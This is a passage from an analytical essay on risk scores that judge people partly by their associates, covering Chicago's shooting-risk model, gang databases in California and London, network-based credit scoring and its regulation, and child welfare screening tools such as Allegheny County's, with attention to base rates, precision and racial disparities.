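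Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6%) were shot. This is 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan and 19 times the rate for everyone the model scored, nearly all of whom had a recent arrest or had repeatedly been victims of crime. The predictions were about right on average for Black, white and Hispanic residents, although the model somewhat overestimated the risk for the highest-scoring Hispanic men.

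The forecast's top 500 still included only 2% of the 4,244 people shot in that period, and a third of the victims had too little contact with the police to get a prediction.

The model had 1,411 features, some of which described the arrests and injuries of people linked to the person scored. The full model's list of 4,244 names included 486 of the victims, and removing the network features barely changed that number. Removing a person's own arrests reduced it by 54, and removing both the network features and the person's own arrests reduced it by 103. The links therefore contain information, but a person's own record supplies most of it. This probably explains why links looked more valuable to Green and colleagues, who compared them with demographic facts rather than arrest histories.

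### An offer of help or an arrest

Whether 16.6% is precise enough depends on how the list is used. Heller and colleagues put the social cost of a gunshot injury at about $2.3 million. If a programme halves the risk of being shot, a place on it for someone in the top 500 is worth 0.166 × 0.5 × $2.3 million, or $190,900. The table repeats this calculation for other groups and adds a deliberately extreme alternative, locking up everyone in the group for the full 18 months. It assumes that nobody gets shot in detention.

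| Group | Share shot in 18 months | Value of halving one person's risk | Years of detention per shooting prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 16.6% | $190,900 | 9 |
| Top 4,244 | 11.5% | about $132,000 | 13 |
| Everyone with a prediction | 0.9% | about $9,900 | 174 |
| All Chicagoans | 0.16% | about $1,800 | 954 |

Good prediction makes an expensive programme affordable. The 417 people in the top 500 who would not have been shot are false positives, but each has only been offered help that he can turn down. The main drawback is that somebody else might have needed the place more. An offer can still do harm if it stigmatises people or draws dangerous attention to them, so it has to be discreet.

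Detention would take nine years of people's freedom to prevent one shooting. The benefit would still exceed the loss for anyone who valued a year of another person's freedom at less than about $255,000, which is a good reason not to base the decision on this calculation. Under American law, an arrest instead requires probable cause to believe that the person has committed a crime, and a forecast that he may be shot is not evidence of one.

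Heller and colleagues also object to giving the predictions to the police because the model predicts who will be shot, not who will shoot someone. The two groups overlap, since people at high risk of being shot are more likely than others to be arrested for a shooting. But nobody has a reliable record of who fires guns in Chicago, so nobody can measure how well the model identifies shooters.

High precision doesn't guarantee that the help will work. READI Chicago, an anti-violence programme, took referrals from a closely related model, outreach workers, and jail, prison and parole staff. It did not give the police information about the men the model picked. The men referred by outreach workers responded better than those the model picked, but the fall in serious violence came only from the outreach referrals whom the model also rated as high risk. Combining outreach workers' judgement with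 the model's ratings seems to have worked better than using either alone.

### CalGang

Gang databases record that a person belongs to a gang or associates with one, but they make no forecast that anyone could check. An officer makes the entry, which can stay on file for years. CalGang, a database shared by police forces across California, listed roughly 150,000 people in 2016, 85% of them Latino or African American, according to Ho's *Auditor calls for DOJ oversight of Calif. gang database*. Under the rules at the time, an officer generally needed two items from a list of criteria that included being seen with documented gang members and frequenting a gang area. A teenager who lived in such an area and walked home with a neighbor who was a documented gang member could meet both. These two criteria are hardly independent evidence, and neither are the texts and family photographs on the Tren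 de Aragua form.

The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) examined the files of four police agencies. It found that 13 of the 100 people it checked should not have been in the database on the evidence available, and that 131 of the 563 criteria recorded against the 100 lacked adequate support. The database recorded one man as having admitted gang membership when he was booked into jail, but his file showed that he had denied it. Statewide, the database contained 42 people whose records made them less than a year old when officers entered them, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members".

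As with the terrorist watchlist, errors in the records don't measure the database's precision. The most troubling result was that the agencies could justify including only one of the nine gangs the auditors reviewed. If an agency enters a group of friends as a gang, everyone who spends time with them becomes a potential associate.

Three agencies admitted using CalGang to screen people for jobs or military service, and at least four appeal cases referred to it as support for expert opinions about gang membership. Police officials nevertheless told the auditors that a listing had little effect on anybody, because CalGang only pointed officers to other records. If that were true, weak evidence might be acceptable. In *Guilt by Association*, a briefing from the Independent Institute think tank, Hofer and Fuentes (2025) describe a man whom CalGang linked to nine shootings. They say the alleged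 link was not based on physical evidence.

The database has since shrunk. In 2020 the Los Angeles police left it after prosecutors charged three officers with falsifying records, and the state's attorney general blocked access to the department's entries, LAist (2020) reported. The department had supplied almost a quarter of the nearly 80,000 names then in the system. The *Attorney General's Annual Report on CalGang for 2025* lists 9,948 entries, and some people appear more than once. Records also expire if officers add nothing new, so the drop of more than 90% since 2016 doesn't show how many of the 2016 entries were wrong.

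The rules are also tighter. An analysis of *SB 1210*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2025–26 session, summarises the current law. Police may not list children under 13. To list anyone as a member or associate, they need reasonable suspicion of more than the company that person keeps, such as actively participating in a gang while knowing about its pattern of crime.

### Gang lists in Chicago and London

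Chicago's inspector general criticised the city's gang records in April 2019, nine months before the review of the risk scores. Officers could label someone a gang member on little evidence, and the police department didn't tell people they had been labelled or give them a way to contest it.

London's Metropolitan Police set up its Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots. The database covered people at risk of committing or suffering gang crime, according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, investigated in 2018. It accepted that the database had a valid purpose but found serious breaches of the law in how the police used it, Local Government Lawyer reported. The breaches included failing to distinguish perpetrators from victims, according to IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data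 protection laws*, and sharing data excessively with outside organisations. The two failings make each other worse. A boy who is on the list because somebody stabbed him needs protection, but a housing officer or college that sees only his name on a gang list may treat him as a threat.

The force removed 374 people from the Matrix to comply with the regulator's order, but maintained that the list had saved lives. In 2022 it settled a legal challenge by agreeing to overhaul the Matrix. In February 2024 it replaced the Matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment, which it describes as a way to identify the most harmful violent offenders. If the new system works as described, it should no longer list people at risk of being stabbed alongside suspected attackers.

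## Credit scores that use other borrowers' behaviour

Loan default is far more common than terrorism or murder, so false alarms make up a smaller share of the people flagged. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (Yang and Vasistha, 2026) used a standard research data set of 307,511 loan applications in which about 8% of applicants defaulted. *Retail credit scoring using fine-grained payment data* (Tobback and Martens, 2017) studied a large European bank where the default rate was 0.77% in a year. The table applies the same invented classifier to both groups and to a search for terrorists. The classifier flags half of all targets and 5% of everyone else.

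| Population | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants in the research data set | 8% | 47% |
| Borrowers at the European bank | 0.77% | 7% |
| Terrorists, at one in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Even in the first row, most of the people flagged would have repaid, but a lender can still profit from refusing them. If it makes $50 when a customer repays and loses $500 when one defaults, then under the cost formula it should refuse anyone with more than a 9% chance of defaulting, including many people who would very probably have repaid. Lenders also find out whether the people they accept repay, so they can measure their mistakes in a way that watchlist officials can't.

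False alarms are therefore a manageable cost of lending, at least for the lender. The harder problem is that a borrower's score depends partly on whether other people pay their bills on time, which she can't control.

### Shops, joint accounts and phone contacts

ABC News reported that, after the broadcast about the cut in Kevin Johnson's credit limit, American Express told its staff to say that where a customer shopped "was never used by itself" as the reason for a reduction. Even if that is true, a minor factor can still decide a borderline case. UPI (2009) reported a concern that customers with good records might lose credit because they had switched to discount stores to save money in the recession.

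CompuCredit marked customers down for paying at bars, billiard halls, massage parlours, tyre shops and marriage counsellors, according to Consumerist's *Use Your Credit Card At A Marriage Counselor*. The FTC (2008) alleged that the company had not properly told customers that it would monitor their purchases for the first 90 days and might cut their limits using a "behavioral" score. A lender that disclosed the same practice could have answered that charge.

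In Britain, the usual link between borrowers is a shared debt. When two people open a joint account or take out a mortgage together, the credit reference agencies record a "financial association", and a lender assessing one of them can look at the other's file. Marriage or a shared address doesn't create an association by itself. Shared debt is probably the easiest association feature to defend, because joint borrowers are generally each liable for the whole debt, so one person's money troubles can become the other's. That reason no longer applies once a couple has separated and closed the account, but the association can stay on file until one of them asks the agencies to remove it.

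Some lending apps, particularly in Africa and Asia, have requested access to borrowers' phone contacts. Lenders could use the contacts for scoring, but some also called relatives and colleagues among them to shame borrowers into paying. In 2023 Google barred personal loan apps in its Play store from reading contacts.

Lenddo, a company that operated in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines, scanned applicants' accounts on services such as Facebook, Gmail and LinkedIn, with their consent. It scored people partly on who their friends were, according to *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016). Facebook holds a patent, granted in 2015, that mentions a cruder method, in which the lender averages the credit ratings of the applicant's friends and rejects the application if the average is too low. The patent is mostly about other uses of social networks, such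 as filtering spam, and there is no public evidence that Facebook ever scored loans this way.

### Wei and colleagues' model

Wei and colleagues modelled a lender that scores people by their friends. Everyone has a true level of creditworthiness, but the lender sees only a noisy record of it. Two people who meet become friends with probability e^(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the difference in their creditworthiness. This probability is 61% for a difference of 1 and 14% for a difference of 2. The tendency of similar people to become friends, called homophily, makes a friend's record informative about the borrower.

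Let *c* be the precision of each record in the statistical sense, meaning 1 divided by the variance of its error. (This is a different quantity from the precision of a flag.) The best estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness is then a weighted average in which

- the applicant's own record has a weight of *c*
- each friend's record has a weight of *c* ÷ (*c* + 1).

A friend's record counts for less than the applicant's own because it is a noisy measure of someone who only roughly resembles the applicant. The weights add up to the precision of the whole estimate, so each additional friend makes the score more accurate on average. Friends of friends add less, and a lender can get most of the benefit from direct contacts.

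Suppose Dana's own record is +1, and she has four friends whose records are all −1. If *c* is 1, her record has a weight of 1 and her friends' records have a combined weight of 2, so her score is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33. The model's formula then estimates her chance of repaying at 42%, compared with 73% from her own record alone. If everyone's records were nine times as precise, her friends would have 29% of the weight instead of 67%, and her estimate would be 61%. Friends' records therefore matter most for people whose own records are uninformative.

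The model assumes independent errors, as does Jensen and colleagues' averaging of linked scores. It would therefore give Dana's friends too much weight if they had all fallen behind on payments because the same factory closed.

### Dropping risky friends

Once people know that their friends affect their scores, they have a reason to avoid anyone with a worse record. In the model, everybody becomes choosier about friends. The lender then has fewer friends' records to use, which reduces accuracy, but the remaining friends are more alike, so each record is more informative.

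The table uses the model's formulas to show how precise the lender's estimate is for a person who starts with ten friends and ends up with five.

| Precision of each person's own record | With ten friends | With five, more similar friends |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (good records) | 18 | 22.8 |
| 1 (poor records) | 6 | 5 |

In this example, when people drop friends, scores become more accurate where individual records are good and less accurate where they are poor. This is a problem for social scoring, because lenders have the strongest reason to look at an applicant's friends when her own record is thin. Wei and colleagues also found that if people care enough about their scores, they may cut their networks so much that the scores become less reliable.

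Scoring people by their friends can leave the poor with fewer friends as well as less credit. In a version of the model with two types of people, good risks become warier of befriending bad risks, and bad risks start avoiding one another because each such friendship is further evidence against them. This happens even if only the bad risks need loans. A bad risk's expected score always falls when good risks exclude them. It rises if bad risks are slightly choosy about befriending one another, but if they are too choosy, their networks become so small that the size itself is evidence that they are bad risks.

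The threat of exclusion may also have a benefit if it pushes people to put their finances in order, especially when their friends are doing the same. But in one version of the model, people whose friends make little effort make less effort themselves.

None of this shows that real borrowers have cut ties with anyone. The model assumes that people can see each other's creditworthiness and know that lenders are looking at it. Johnson couldn't have avoided the shops that counted against him, because American Express wouldn't name them. Such secrecy prevents people from changing their behaviour to suit a score, but it also prevents them from challenging it. It is much easier to delete a friend on Facebook than to stop seeing one, so I expect people would remove online contacts long before they gave up friendships. Wei and colleagues didn't model that, or a market in fake friendships, though they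 expected less informative ties to make the scores less useful.

### How much links add to ordinary credit data

Tobback and Martens had data on five months of payments by 2.6 million clients of the European bank. Of the clients who had exchanged money with at least one defaulter, 52% defaulted themselves, compared with 0.77% of clients overall. Their odds of default were therefore about 140 times the overall odds.

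The researchers scored clients by averaging the outcomes of the people they had paid or received money from, much as Macskassy and Provost did with suspects but in a single step. They also pulled each score towards the bank's average default rate, to avoid extreme values for people with few contacts. The correction was weak, since by their formula someone whose only contact was a defaulter they had exchanged payments with in all five months would score about 72%. With nine more contacts who repaid, the same person would score about 10%.

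On its own, the network of direct payments had a lower AUC than the bank's existing ratings, but a combination of the two did better than either. Among the 1% of clients with the highest scores, the network found more than twice as many defaulters as the ratings did, but among the top 5% it found only about 10% more.

Links through shared payees were weaker evidence than direct payments, even though the researchers gave little weight to payees that many clients had in common. Card payments in shops were the weakest evidence of all, and a network built only from them did worse than the bank's own ratings. American Express had used this kind of link against Johnson.

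The results probably overstate how well direct payments predict default. Every loan was in good standing at the end of 2014, and the study tried to predict which would default in 2015. The defaults among a client's contacts must therefore also have happened in 2015, so a bank making the forecast in January could not have known about them. Part of the 52% may also come from couples who pay each other and struggle with the same household bills. The study shows that defaults cluster among people who pay each other, but a fair test of forecasting would have used only contacts who had already defaulted.

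Researchers have found that phone calls add information too. In a test on credit card applicants, they passed influence from earlier defaulters through a network of calls, and combining call records with the usual bank data significantly raised the AUC. The most profitable model, however, used only features of calling behaviour. The review *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) credits María Óskarsdóttir and Cristián Bravo's 2021 work with pioneering models that combine several kinds of link and showing that borrowers' connections can improve predictions substantially.

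Recent results for businesses are easier to interpret. *DefaultGNN* (2026) describes a graph neural network that scores firms by their buyers and sellers. Its developers worked with Techfin Ratings, a licensed rating agency, and simulated a lender adding the network's scores to the agency's existing ones.

| | Approved before | Approved after | Default rate among approved firms |
|---|---|---|---|
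| Companies | 51.57% | 58.52% | 0.41%, unchanged |
| Sole proprietors | 36.13% | 47.24% | 0.14%, falling to 0.11% |

Out of 1,000 sole proprietors, about 111 more would get credit, without any increase in the default rate. These links should also matter because a supplier whose main customer goes bankrupt may never get paid, which directly affects its ability to repay. Johnson's ability to repay did not change when a stranger who used the same shop missed a payment.

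Other gains have been smaller. *Credit Risk Analysis for SMEs Using Graph Neural Networks in Supply Chain* (2025) tested a small-business lending model that included links for transactions and social ties. Cutting the number of facts recorded about each link from 160 to 52 lowered the AUC by only 0.015, though this measures the value of detail about the links, not of the links themselves. Yang and Vasistha built a graph with more than 31 million points and found that graph neural networks alone added little to a good conventional model. Their graph connected applicants to their own past loans and payments, so the results are not evidence for or against scoring people by their associates.

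### Borrowers with no credit history

The best argument for these methods is that the alternative is often no loan. A lender that knows nothing about an applicant may refuse her however creditworthy she is, and then even weak evidence from her friends can only improve her chances. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) argues that phone data could provide scores for hundreds of millions of people who lack collateral, a financial history or access to a bank.

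There is good evidence that such scores can work. Björkegren and Grissen's *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (2017) matched call records to repayments of credit from a South American phone company. For people with thin credit histories, its method predicted default better than credit bureau data did, and it worked about as well for people with no history. The fifth of borrowers it scored as riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth it scored as safest.

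But Björkegren and Grissen's predictions came from how borrowers used their phones rather than from a count of friends who had defaulted. If a person's own habits provide most of the benefit, lenders can widen access to credit without penalising people for their friends' conduct. They would still collect very private data, often in countries where privacy rules are incomplete and rarely enforced.

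The argument is also weaker for people who already have good records. Adding their friends' behaviour would help some of them and hurt others, like Dana. According to INFORMS's *No credit history?*, a press release from the journal's publisher, Wei and colleagues cautiously concluded that, with appropriate regulation, better access to credit should outweigh the risks of segregation and discrimination. The press release also mentions the sensible safeguard of giving an applicant's own actions more weight than her friends'.

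### What lenders have to explain

American law has no general ban on association features. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, religion and sex, and the official commentary on its main regulation extends this to the characteristics of people an applicant associates with. A lender therefore can't lower an applicant's score for having Black friends, but it may be able to for having friends who defaulted. These are hard to separate in practice, because people of the same race or religion often befriend one another and may also have similar credit records.

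Lenders must also give specific reasons when they refuse credit or cut an individual customer's limit. This rule is probably why American Express sent Johnson the letter. In 2023 guidance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a vague reason such as "purchasing history" would probably not be enough. It said a lender might have to specify the type of business or what the customer bought, and by that standard American Express should have told Johnson more.

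A lender in Finland refused a man credit for an online purchase because of repayment statistics for people of his age, sex, native language and place of residence. He had no record of missed payments, and the lender didn't look at his income or credit history. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that this was discrimination and prohibited the practice, with the threat of a €100,000 fine. The ruling rested on the lender's use of protected characteristics, so it didn't establish a general right to a score free of other people's behaviour.

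EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so credit agencies can't avoid the rules by leaving the final step to lenders.

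In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The scoring company gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had actually used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

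This right is harder to use when the data are about other people. If a lender told Dana that it would have approved her had two of her friends repaid their loans, she would understand the decision but could neither check it nor do much about it. Naming the friends would reveal their private finances. The Court ruled that a company must give disputed information about third parties, or trade secrets, to a regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. Austria's general exemption for trade secrets was incompatible with this rule. A judge could therefore check whether Dana's friends had defaulted, even if she never learned which ones.

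The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of the high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of the data and allow for human oversight, and lenders must assess the effects on people's rights before using them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them until December 2027. The Act doesn't list which facts a credit score may use, although it bans some forms of social scoring.

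The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from November 2026, requires lenders to judge creditworthiness from relevant information about the consumer's finances, and it doesn't allow social networks as an outside source. This would rule out a Lenddo-style score for the loans the directive covers. It is less clear whether a bank could still use payments between its own customers, as Tobback and Martens proposed, because the bank already holds those records.

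## Child welfare scores built from family and household records

American Express lowered Kevin Johnson's credit limit because of strangers who had used the same shops. Child welfare agencies have a better reason to look at other people's records, because most people who abuse or neglect a child live with that child. Many of the inputs to a child's score describe parents, siblings and other people in the home. When a score is too high, the whole family may go through a needless investigation.

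Much of the research concerns the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team that built it.

### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the process in a review of research on the tool:

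1. Someone phones to report a concern. The call screener records the allegation and the names of the children, the parents and the alleged abuser, and adds anyone else relevant in the household. The result is called a referral.
2. The screener checks the names against the county's data warehouse, which holds records from child protection, the jail, publicly funded mental health care and other services.
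3. For each child, a model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.
4. The software turns each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and keeps only the highest score on the referral.
5. If that score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the form defaults to an investigation. If it is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the form defaults to no investigation. In all other cases the screener sees the score and decides.

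Supervisors can override both defaults. State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations whatever the score, so the tool matters for the rest. These made up 79% of referrals in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

The county has kept the high-risk cut-off at 18 but has moved the low-risk one. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' report on the second version of the model, describes the earlier low-risk rule, which required a score of 10 or less and every child to be at least 12 years old. At that time, 24% of referrals fell under the high-risk default and 4% under the low-risk one.

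### Inputs about relatives

The developers started with 451 possible inputs for the second version and kept 126. Their list labels many of them by the role of the person each input describes.

| Whose record | Examples | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Months in the county jail in the last three years | Yes |
| Parents | Ever on juvenile probation | No |
| Alleged abuser | Ever in the county jail, ever on juvenile probation | No |
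| Other children on the referral | Referrals in the last 90 days, months on juvenile probation in the last year | Yes |
| Parents at the child's birth | Mother's age, education and marital status, father's age | No |
| The child | Time in foster care in the last 18 months | Yes |
| The child | Any earlier referral | No |

Suppose a woman was on juvenile probation at 15 and is now 35 with three children. The probation input is switched on for each child and will stay on, even if she has never been in trouble since. The list doesn't show how much this would change a score because it omits the weights, which the county supplies on request.

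Some of these inputs are plausible evidence about a child's safety. A father's recent release from jail, for example, may have changed the household a good deal. An old probation record is harder to justify, and it might still predict removal mainly because caseworkers consider it when they assess a family.

Several inputs also depend on income. The developers dropped welfare and food-stamp records from the second version because the data had changed since the first. They kept the neighbourhood poverty rate and whether Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, had paid for the child's birth. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 study by Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, argues that such decisions are contestable policy choices, even when developers can defend them as improving accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) summarises their concern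 that the tool brings more scrutiny to people for being poor, because using public services is largely a sign of poverty. A parent who gets therapy through a public clinic may appear in the county's data, while one who pays a private therapist probably won't.

Gerchick and colleagues also questioned the rule that gives a whole referral the score of its highest-scoring child. Each score covers 5% of the children in the historical data, so scores of 18 to 20 cover 15%. Yet the high-risk default applies to 24% of referrals, presumably in large part because any one child can trigger it. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with one child would have a 15% chance of reaching 18, and a family with three children a 39% chance. Siblings share most of their records, so the real difference is smaller, but large families are still more likely to reach 18.

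### Removal is common and death is rare

The developers trained the model on children whose families the county had investigated between 2010 and 2014. Of these cases, 18% ended in removal within two years, which was the base rate.

The high-risk rule flagged 23.8% of the referrals held back for testing. In 47.6% of the flagged referrals, at least one child was in care within two years. (The text of the report gives 43%.) The rule flagged 53.7% of all referrals that led to a removal. These figures imply a base rate of 21%, a false positive rate of 16% and a likelihood ratio of about 3.4.

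That ratio is far smaller than SKYNET's 6,250. The tool's precision is nearly 50% only because removal is common among families the county has investigated. The table shows the precision a flag with the same ratio would have for rarer outcomes.

| Outcome | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Removal within two years, investigated referrals in Allegheny County | 21% | 48% |
| Removal during a 17-month trial, all reported children in a Colorado county | 2% | 6.5% |
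| Death from abuse or neglect within two years, reported children in Illinois | about 0.13% | 0.45% |

The Illinois base rate is a rough upper estimate. NPR Illinois (2014) reported that deaths from abuse or neglect had topped 100 in 2013, a 30-year high. A company working for the state later scored about 150,000 cases in two years. The estimate assumes that someone had reported every child who died.

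A hospital study by the Allegheny developers and colleagues also shows how much the choice of outcome matters. They linked 47,305 reported children to the records of Pittsburgh's children's hospital. Among the 5% with the highest scores, 2.0% had received treatment for an abuse injury, against 0.2% of the lower-scoring half. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits. Yet 98% of the highest-scoring children had no abuse injury in the hospital's records, although about 55% of the cases that score 20 end in removal. Those children were not necessarily safe, because hospitals miss some abuse and neglect often leaves no injury.

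The developers used cancer as a check, since a score that measures maltreatment shouldn't predict it. The score didn't predict cancer in the 2020 hospital study. Vaithianathan and colleagues had also reported in 2019 that the score passed this check, but their figures are less clear. Among children who were not Black, those with a high-risk referral had 1.68 times the odds of a later cancer visit, a statistically significant difference and slightly larger than the 1.60 for abuse injuries. This could be chance, or some high-scoring children may have gone to that hospital more often.

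They also corrected an error in their testing of the first version. They had put each child in either the training data or the test data, but had split some siblings between the two. Siblings share many inputs and often the same outcome, so the training data contained information about some of the test outcomes. This made the reported AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 too high. For the second version, they kept all the children on a referral in the same set, and the AUC was 0.76.

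Other models have done far worse. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes one that predicted abuse and neglect from insurance claims. It flagged 98.5% of the children it was meant to identify, but also 90.5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. Its accuracy was 75%, compared with about 73% for flagging every child.

### Illinois and the 4,100 near-certain tragedies

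The Illinois child welfare agency paid for a program called Rapid Safety Feedback, from the Florida non-profit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology. Jackson and Marx (2017) reported in the *Chicago Tribune* that the program gave each child named in a hotline allegation a score from 1 to 100. The agency said publicly that the score rated the child's risk of being killed or severely injured within two years. The program gave about 4,100 children a probability of 90% or more.

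If those probabilities had been right, at least 3,690 of these children would have died or suffered severe injuries within two years. At the 2013 rate, abuse and neglect would have killed about 200 children in Illinois in two years. If severe injuries were five times as common as deaths, the whole state would have had about 1,200 victims, less than a third of the number the scores implied for this group.

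With 1,200 victims among 150,000 cases, the base rate is 0.8%. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, evidence about a child would have had to multiply the odds by about 1,100 to raise that child's probability of being a victim to 90%. That is more than 300 times the likelihood ratio for Allegheny's high-risk flag.

Eckerd Connects replied that the scores showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, "not that it will result in an outcome of death or serious injury". The agency's computer system, however, displayed the scores as probabilities. The company called the wording "confusing" and said it had corrected the wording as soon as it learned of the problem. It also said that 4,100 cases were less than 3% of those it had analysed.

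This is a fair defence of the ranking, but not of the numbers on the screen. If the 4,100 cases had included half of my hypothetical 1,200 victims, about 15% of the children on the list would have been victims. An experienced reviewer could have used such a list well, and Eckerd recommended that trained reviewers, not front-line caseworkers, use the scores. Instead, the alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers, according to The Chronicle of Social Change.

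DCFS didn't treat the probabilities as true either. The *OIG Annual Report 2018* (Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General, 2018) found that DCFS had sent families to private agencies that were not allowed to refuse a case, even when the child supposedly had a 99% chance of death or serious injury. The inspector general argued that officials who saw such a rating should at least have asked whether the child needed a court's protection or more services.

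Associated Press (2017) reported that B.J. Walker, the agency's director, ended the $366,000 program in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". The program had not rated Semaj Crosby or Itachi Boyle as high-risk. Both died before they were two, after several investigations of their families. These are serious misses, but even a useful screening tool will miss some deaths. To judge the ranking, the agency would have had to find what share of the children later killed or badly hurt had high scores. Errors in the data would have complicated that test. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) attributes the program's failings to both the company and the agency.

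### How staff handled wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers see whether staff acted on wrong scores. After the scoring tool launched in 2016, some database queries returned zero instead of a person's real history, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Most errors were small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 referrals.

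Staff paid attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the referrals that would have triggered the high-risk default, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all referrals investigated stayed at around 45%, probably because the agency was already investigating as many families as it could. The default therefore moved investigations from some families to others.

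But staff didn't rely on the displayed score alone. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one shown, and about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right, because more than half of the underscored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all referrals shown as high-risk and 57% of those shown as high-risk by mistake. Some of the mislabeled families may have needed a visit because of the allegation itself. Among referrals with lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable sign that staff noticed when the score was too high.

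Staff could catch the errors partly because the correct records were still in the county's data system. That helps when software misreads a record, but not when the record itself is wrong. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and those hired since may be quicker to trust it. According to the county's 2024 review, some screeners felt pressured to follow the scores. They didn't know which facts the model used, so they reran it with slightly different data to find out.

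More recent evidence also suggests that scores have a limited effect. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score disagreed with their own view, they usually kept their view, saying that the algorithm relied too much on history and didn't account for the context.

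### Racial gaps with and without the tool

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of child welfare screening decisions in Allegheny County. If the county's algorithm had decided alone, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this as staff reducing the algorithm's racial bias by overriding its mistakes.

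The county's review, by contrast, concludes that the tool is reducing racial gaps. It cites Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose comparison group was referrals that the tool didn't affect. Among the highest-risk referrals, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. The gap in removals among investigated families fell from 4.3 points to 1.2.

Both findings can be true. Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff who didn't. Decisions made from the score alone can be more unequal than staff decisions, and the score can still make staff decisions more equal, for example by showing staff that a particular Black family is at low risk. The first result is a strong argument against automating the decision, but it doesn't show that the county should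 go back to deciding without a score.

The Stanford evaluations had results similar to those of Rittenhouse and colleagues, though the cause is somewhat uncertain. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By these measures, according to Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the tool helped staff identify children who needed services and was associated with modestly smaller racial gaps in case openings. The county's review also covers the second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, which found that the gap in investigations had shrunk by 32%.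 But the county's rate of opening cases fell by about the same proportion for allegations it had to investigate anyway, so something other than the tool may have been changing too.

### Grimon and Mills's randomised trial

The best evidence in favour of these tools comes from a trial in one Colorado county, reported by Grimon and Mills (2025) in *Better Together?*. The teams deciding whom to investigate could see a score from a similar model for only half of the households, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran for 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five people discussed each referral. They didn't have to follow the score or even look it up, but they looked it up in at least 73% of cases.

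Grimon and Mills took their main outcome from hospital records, which neither the agency nor the model's developers controlled. They combined six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as visits for injuries or substance exposure, into an index of harm.

| Outcome | Effect of access to the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Hospital visits for injury | 21% lower | 0.068 |
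| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 60% fewer | 0.004 |

For every 1,000 children there were about 166 injury visits without the score and 132 with it. These benefits would be valuable if real, but the statistical evidence is moderate. None of the six components was significant at the usual 5% level by itself, but all six estimates went in the right direction. The researchers chose the components before the trial but not how to combine them, and the 60% result wasn't in their plan. Children whose scores were temporarily unavailable to the team did about as well as the control group, as one would expect if seeing the score was what helped.

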